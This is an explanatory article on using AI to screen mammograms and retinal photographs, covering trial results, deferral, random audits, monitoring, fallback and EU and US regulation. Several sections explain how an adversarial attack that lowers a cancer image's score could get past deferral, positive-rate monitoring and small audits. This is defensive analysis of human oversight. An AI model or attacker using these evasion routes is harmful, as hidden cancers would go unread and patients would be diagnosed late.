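In most of Europe, two people read each screening mammogram. Replacing one of them with software reduces the amount of human reading but creates more disagreements for someone to settle. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues simulated this in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), using Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. Initial human readings fell by 46%, while arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would have fallen by about a third.

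One reader with the software found 231 cancers that two readers had missed, and missed 40 that two readers had found. That is a good trade-off on ordinary images. An attack would make it worse, because the one remaining reader would have to catch every cancer that the software wrongly called normal, and the arbitrator would then have to agree.

Across the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, replacing a reader with software left the cancer detection rate about the same, and its effect on recalls varied. Most of the studies were simulations on old images, so the readers could not have changed their behaviour in response to the software.

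### Letting software decide how many people read

The strongest evidence for any of these arrangements comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with software. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software showed marks on suspicious areas only for scores of 8 and above.

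*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Their counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

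| | With software | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher with software. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that software reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity is better supported, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method.

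The MASAI, PRAIM and GEMINI studies measured ordinary performance on images that nobody is known to have altered. None of them tested resistance to attack, so high sensitivity in MASAI is not evidence that the arrangement would catch a deliberately hidden cancer.

Under MASAI's reading rule, an attack that lowered a mammogram's score could also reduce the scrutiny it receives. Suppose a mammogram with an obvious cancer would normally score 10, so two radiologists would read it with the suspicious area marked. If an attacker lowered the score to 1, only one radiologist would read it, without marks and with a reassuring score in view. That radiologist might well see the cancer anyway, which is a strong reason to keep at least one reader for every image. An NHS trial of nearly 700,000 women is now testing whether one specialist is enough for most mammograms, and NHS England promises in *First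 women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that a specialist will still see every scan.

### Clearing images that nobody reads

Letting software clear low-risk images without a radiologist reading them saves the most work. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 31,301 women in Spain. The software classified the lowest-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. They found 15% more cancers, presumably because the software helped them with those images, but also recalled almost 15% more women. Ordinary double reading ran in parallel, so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

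Studies of old images suggest how many cancers would go unread in ordinary use. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), a cautious threshold cut reading by 17% and left unread 1% of the cancers that radiologists had correctly identified, while a looser one cut reading by 47% and left 7% unread. Newer software appears to do better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a Norwegian study in which clearing about 70% of examinations would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In PRAIM, 45 of 2,881 cancers (1.6%) were in examinations tagged "normal".

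These losses are small, and the extra cancers found elsewhere may outweigh them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's. But all of these percentages depend on a low score meaning a low risk. An attack could give a high-risk image a low score, and nobody would then read that image.

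In autonomous retinal screening, nobody has to read the photographs of patients with a negative result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, an autonomous screening system.

Reported accuracy varies widely among products and settings. EyeArt, a competing product, detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral in an evaluation of 30,405 English screening episodes, cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a third product missed none of the cases that needed referral among 1,051 patients seen in 2025, but there were only 25 such cases, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that software used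 in a public health centre in India detected 78.9% of the cases that needed referral, but only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

Researchers could calculate these figures only because people had also graded the photographs. A clinic that relies on the software alone has no such comparison and would not know whether the software's sensitivity was closer to 96% or to 79%. Autonomous screening can still be worthwhile, because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young patients to 100%.

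### Deferral, and why a confident error defeats it

A programme could instead use deferral, in which the software clears only the images it is confident about and sends uncertain ones to a person. The best-known system is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*.

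CoDoC is a small program that works alongside an existing diagnostic model and does not need the images. It learns from the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis in past cases. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the model or clinicians are more reliable. Suppose the model was right 99.5% of the time and clinicians 98% on past images scoring below 0.1, while the model was right 80% of the time and clinicians 90% on those scoring between 0.1 and 0.7. CoDoC would then accept the model's answer for a new image scoring 0.05 and defer to a clinician for one scoring 0.4.

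On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. PRAIM used a related design in live screening. Its software classified an examination only when its confidence was high, which left about 40% unclassified, but radiologists still read every examination.

Deferral relies on a model's score to indicate how likely the model is to be wrong. This often works on ordinary images, because many errors occur on borderline cases, but an attack can make the model give a wrong answer with a confident score. Suppose a cancer scores 0.97 and an attacker lowers the score to 0.01. CoDoC has learned that scores near zero are almost always right, so it accepts the answer and no clinician sees the image. The networks that Finlayson and colleagues attacked were almost completely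 confident in their wrong answers.

Deferral would catch some weaker attacks. If the attacker could lower the score only to 0.4, or stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, the image would fall in the uncertain range and go to a person. An attacker who knew about the deferral rule would continue until the score fell below that range. They could also push thousands of healthy images into the uncertain range, which would overload the clinicians.

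Using a separate model to decide which cases to defer to human reviewers would help only if the attack did not also work on that model. Choosing cases at random avoids this problem because no change to the image can affect the choice.

### Random audits

In a random audit, people read a fixed share of the images that the software has cleared. A 5% audit would itself find only about 40 of the 1,000 altered cancers in the earlier example. It is mainly useful as an alarm, because 40 obvious cancers among cleared images would show that something was badly wrong. If the programme then read the other 950 altered images, it would find about 760 more. That would bring the total to the 800 that one reader would have found at the start, but some patients would have been diagnosed months later.

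A smaller attack is harder to notice. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, of whom 600 have cancer, and the software clears two-thirds of the mammograms. An attacker hides 60 of the cancers. Each hidden cancer has a 5% chance of being audited, and the reader finds 80% of those audited, so the audit has a 4% chance of catching each one. It would find two or three a year on average, with a 9% chance of finding none. Without an attack, the cleared images might include about ten cancers, at the rate seen in PRAIM, and the audit would usually find one or none of them. Finding two or three is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

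| Audit | Extra readings a year | Hidden cancers found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3,333 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 13,333 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 66,667 | 48 |

If two people read every mammogram that the software does not clear, the programme already does 66,667 readings a year, so a 5% audit adds 5% to the workload. That increase seems modest, given that the programme would otherwise have no information about its cleared images.

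The audit works only if the attacker cannot predict which images it will include. A program separate from the diagnostic software should choose them, preferably after the software has given its result. The chosen images should go into the ordinary reading list without a label. A reader who knew that software had already cleared an image would expect to find nothing, so automation bias could affect the audit itself.

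Clinics that use autonomous retinal software could run a similar audit by sending a remote grader a random sample of the photographs that the software read as negative. A clinic that screens 1,000 people a year and gets 700 negative results would send 35 sets of photographs for a 5% audit. A single clinic would learn little from so few, so manufacturers or health systems would have to combine results from many clinics.

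### Watching the rate of positive results

A sudden change in the share of images that software marks as positive can reveal a fault without anyone reading more images. Kelly and colleagues found a fault this way when they ran Google's software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, and the new images dated from 2023.

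| | Software's recall rate, first weeks | First reader's recall rate, same weeks | Software's recall rate after the threshold changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The researchers noticed the problem after about two weeks and raised the threshold. Equipment can cause similar shifts. In their earlier test on old images, the same software recalled 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from one model of machine and 10.9% of those from a newer model by the same manufacturer. For this reason, De Vries and colleagues postponed changes to the mammography machines during GEMINI.

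Whether monitoring works depends on how many images the fault affects. Suppose a clinic screens 500 women a week and the software normally calls 5% of them positive. That gives an average of 25 positive results a week, and chance typically moves the number up or down by about five. A fault that raised the rate to 11% would produce 55 positive results, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But about three of the 500 women have cancer. If an attacker hid all three cancers, the number of positive results would fall from 25 to 22, which is within the normal weekly variation.

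Monitoring therefore works well against a misadjusted camera or a faint pattern added to every image, but poorly against an attacker who alters only images that show cancer. Even faults that affect many images can be hard to spot early, because results can swing widely from week to week, as Kelly and colleagues found for both the software and the readers.

Counting takes almost no effort, but the count is easier to interpret when people also read the images. In London, the first reader's recall rate showed that the software was the main source of the excess. A programme in which software clears most images has no human reader's recall rate for those images. Interval cancers provide a more direct check on what the software missed, but they take time to appear, and MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count them.

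### What happens when the software stops working

A fallback procedure sets out who reads the images when the software fails, rejects an image or is suspected of malfunctioning. These problems are common enough to need routine planning. During the GEMINI study, the images of 29.1% of women never reached the software, because an old coding error ended a computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The software also rejected about a tenth of the examinations it received, because they fell outside its intended use. No patient was disadvantaged, because two people were reading every mammogram anyway.

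The same fault could be dangerous where software clears images without human review. If the system treated a missing result as normal, nearly a third of women would have had no reading at all. Any image without a valid result should therefore go to a person. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a programme that replaces its second reader with software must still be able to call on a human reader.

Fallback also depends on the software rejecting images it cannot grade. In the Indian retinal study, human graders considered the photographs of 50 eyes unreadable, in many cases because of cataracts. The software rejected only 8% of these and gave results for the rest.

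The most expensive part of a fallback is spare capacity. In MASAI, radiologists made 61,248 readings with the software. At the control group's rate, the same women would have needed about 110,000, so switching off the software would have increased the radiologists' work by about 80%. In the Spanish trial, clearing low-risk images reduced the workload by 63.6%, and returning to ordinary double reading would almost triple it. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not return to double reading quickly, so its managers would have a strong incentive to keep using software they had reason to distrust.

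A programme could limit the problem by keeping one reader for every image and planning to suspend the second reading if the software fails. It could also delay routine appointments. Both plans have drawbacks, but they are easier to carry out than hiring breast radiologists at short notice.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk because medical device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Two articles of the Act address attacks and human review.

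Article 14, on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not specify how many people should read an image, or whether they should read it before seeing the output. A manufacturer could therefore argue that autonomous screening complies if people monitor it properly, and regulators have not yet settled how much monitoring is enough.

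Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that manufacturers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to. It also mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so its practical effect will depend on technical standards and on the bodies that assess devices.

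Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed this to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Devices already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so some of today's software could remain in use for years without meeting either article's requirements.

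In the United States, FDA guidance describes what the agency expects but does not bind manufacturers. The January 2025 draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification, among the threats manufacturers should consider. It also recommends that manufacturers explain how they will monitor the device's performance after sale and how users will work with it.

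The agency's separate guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers identify likely attacks, test their defences and plan for updates. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can patch an operating system flaw within weeks, but there is no equivalent patch for a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Until there is one, the plan would have to rely on controlling access to the images and on people who read them.
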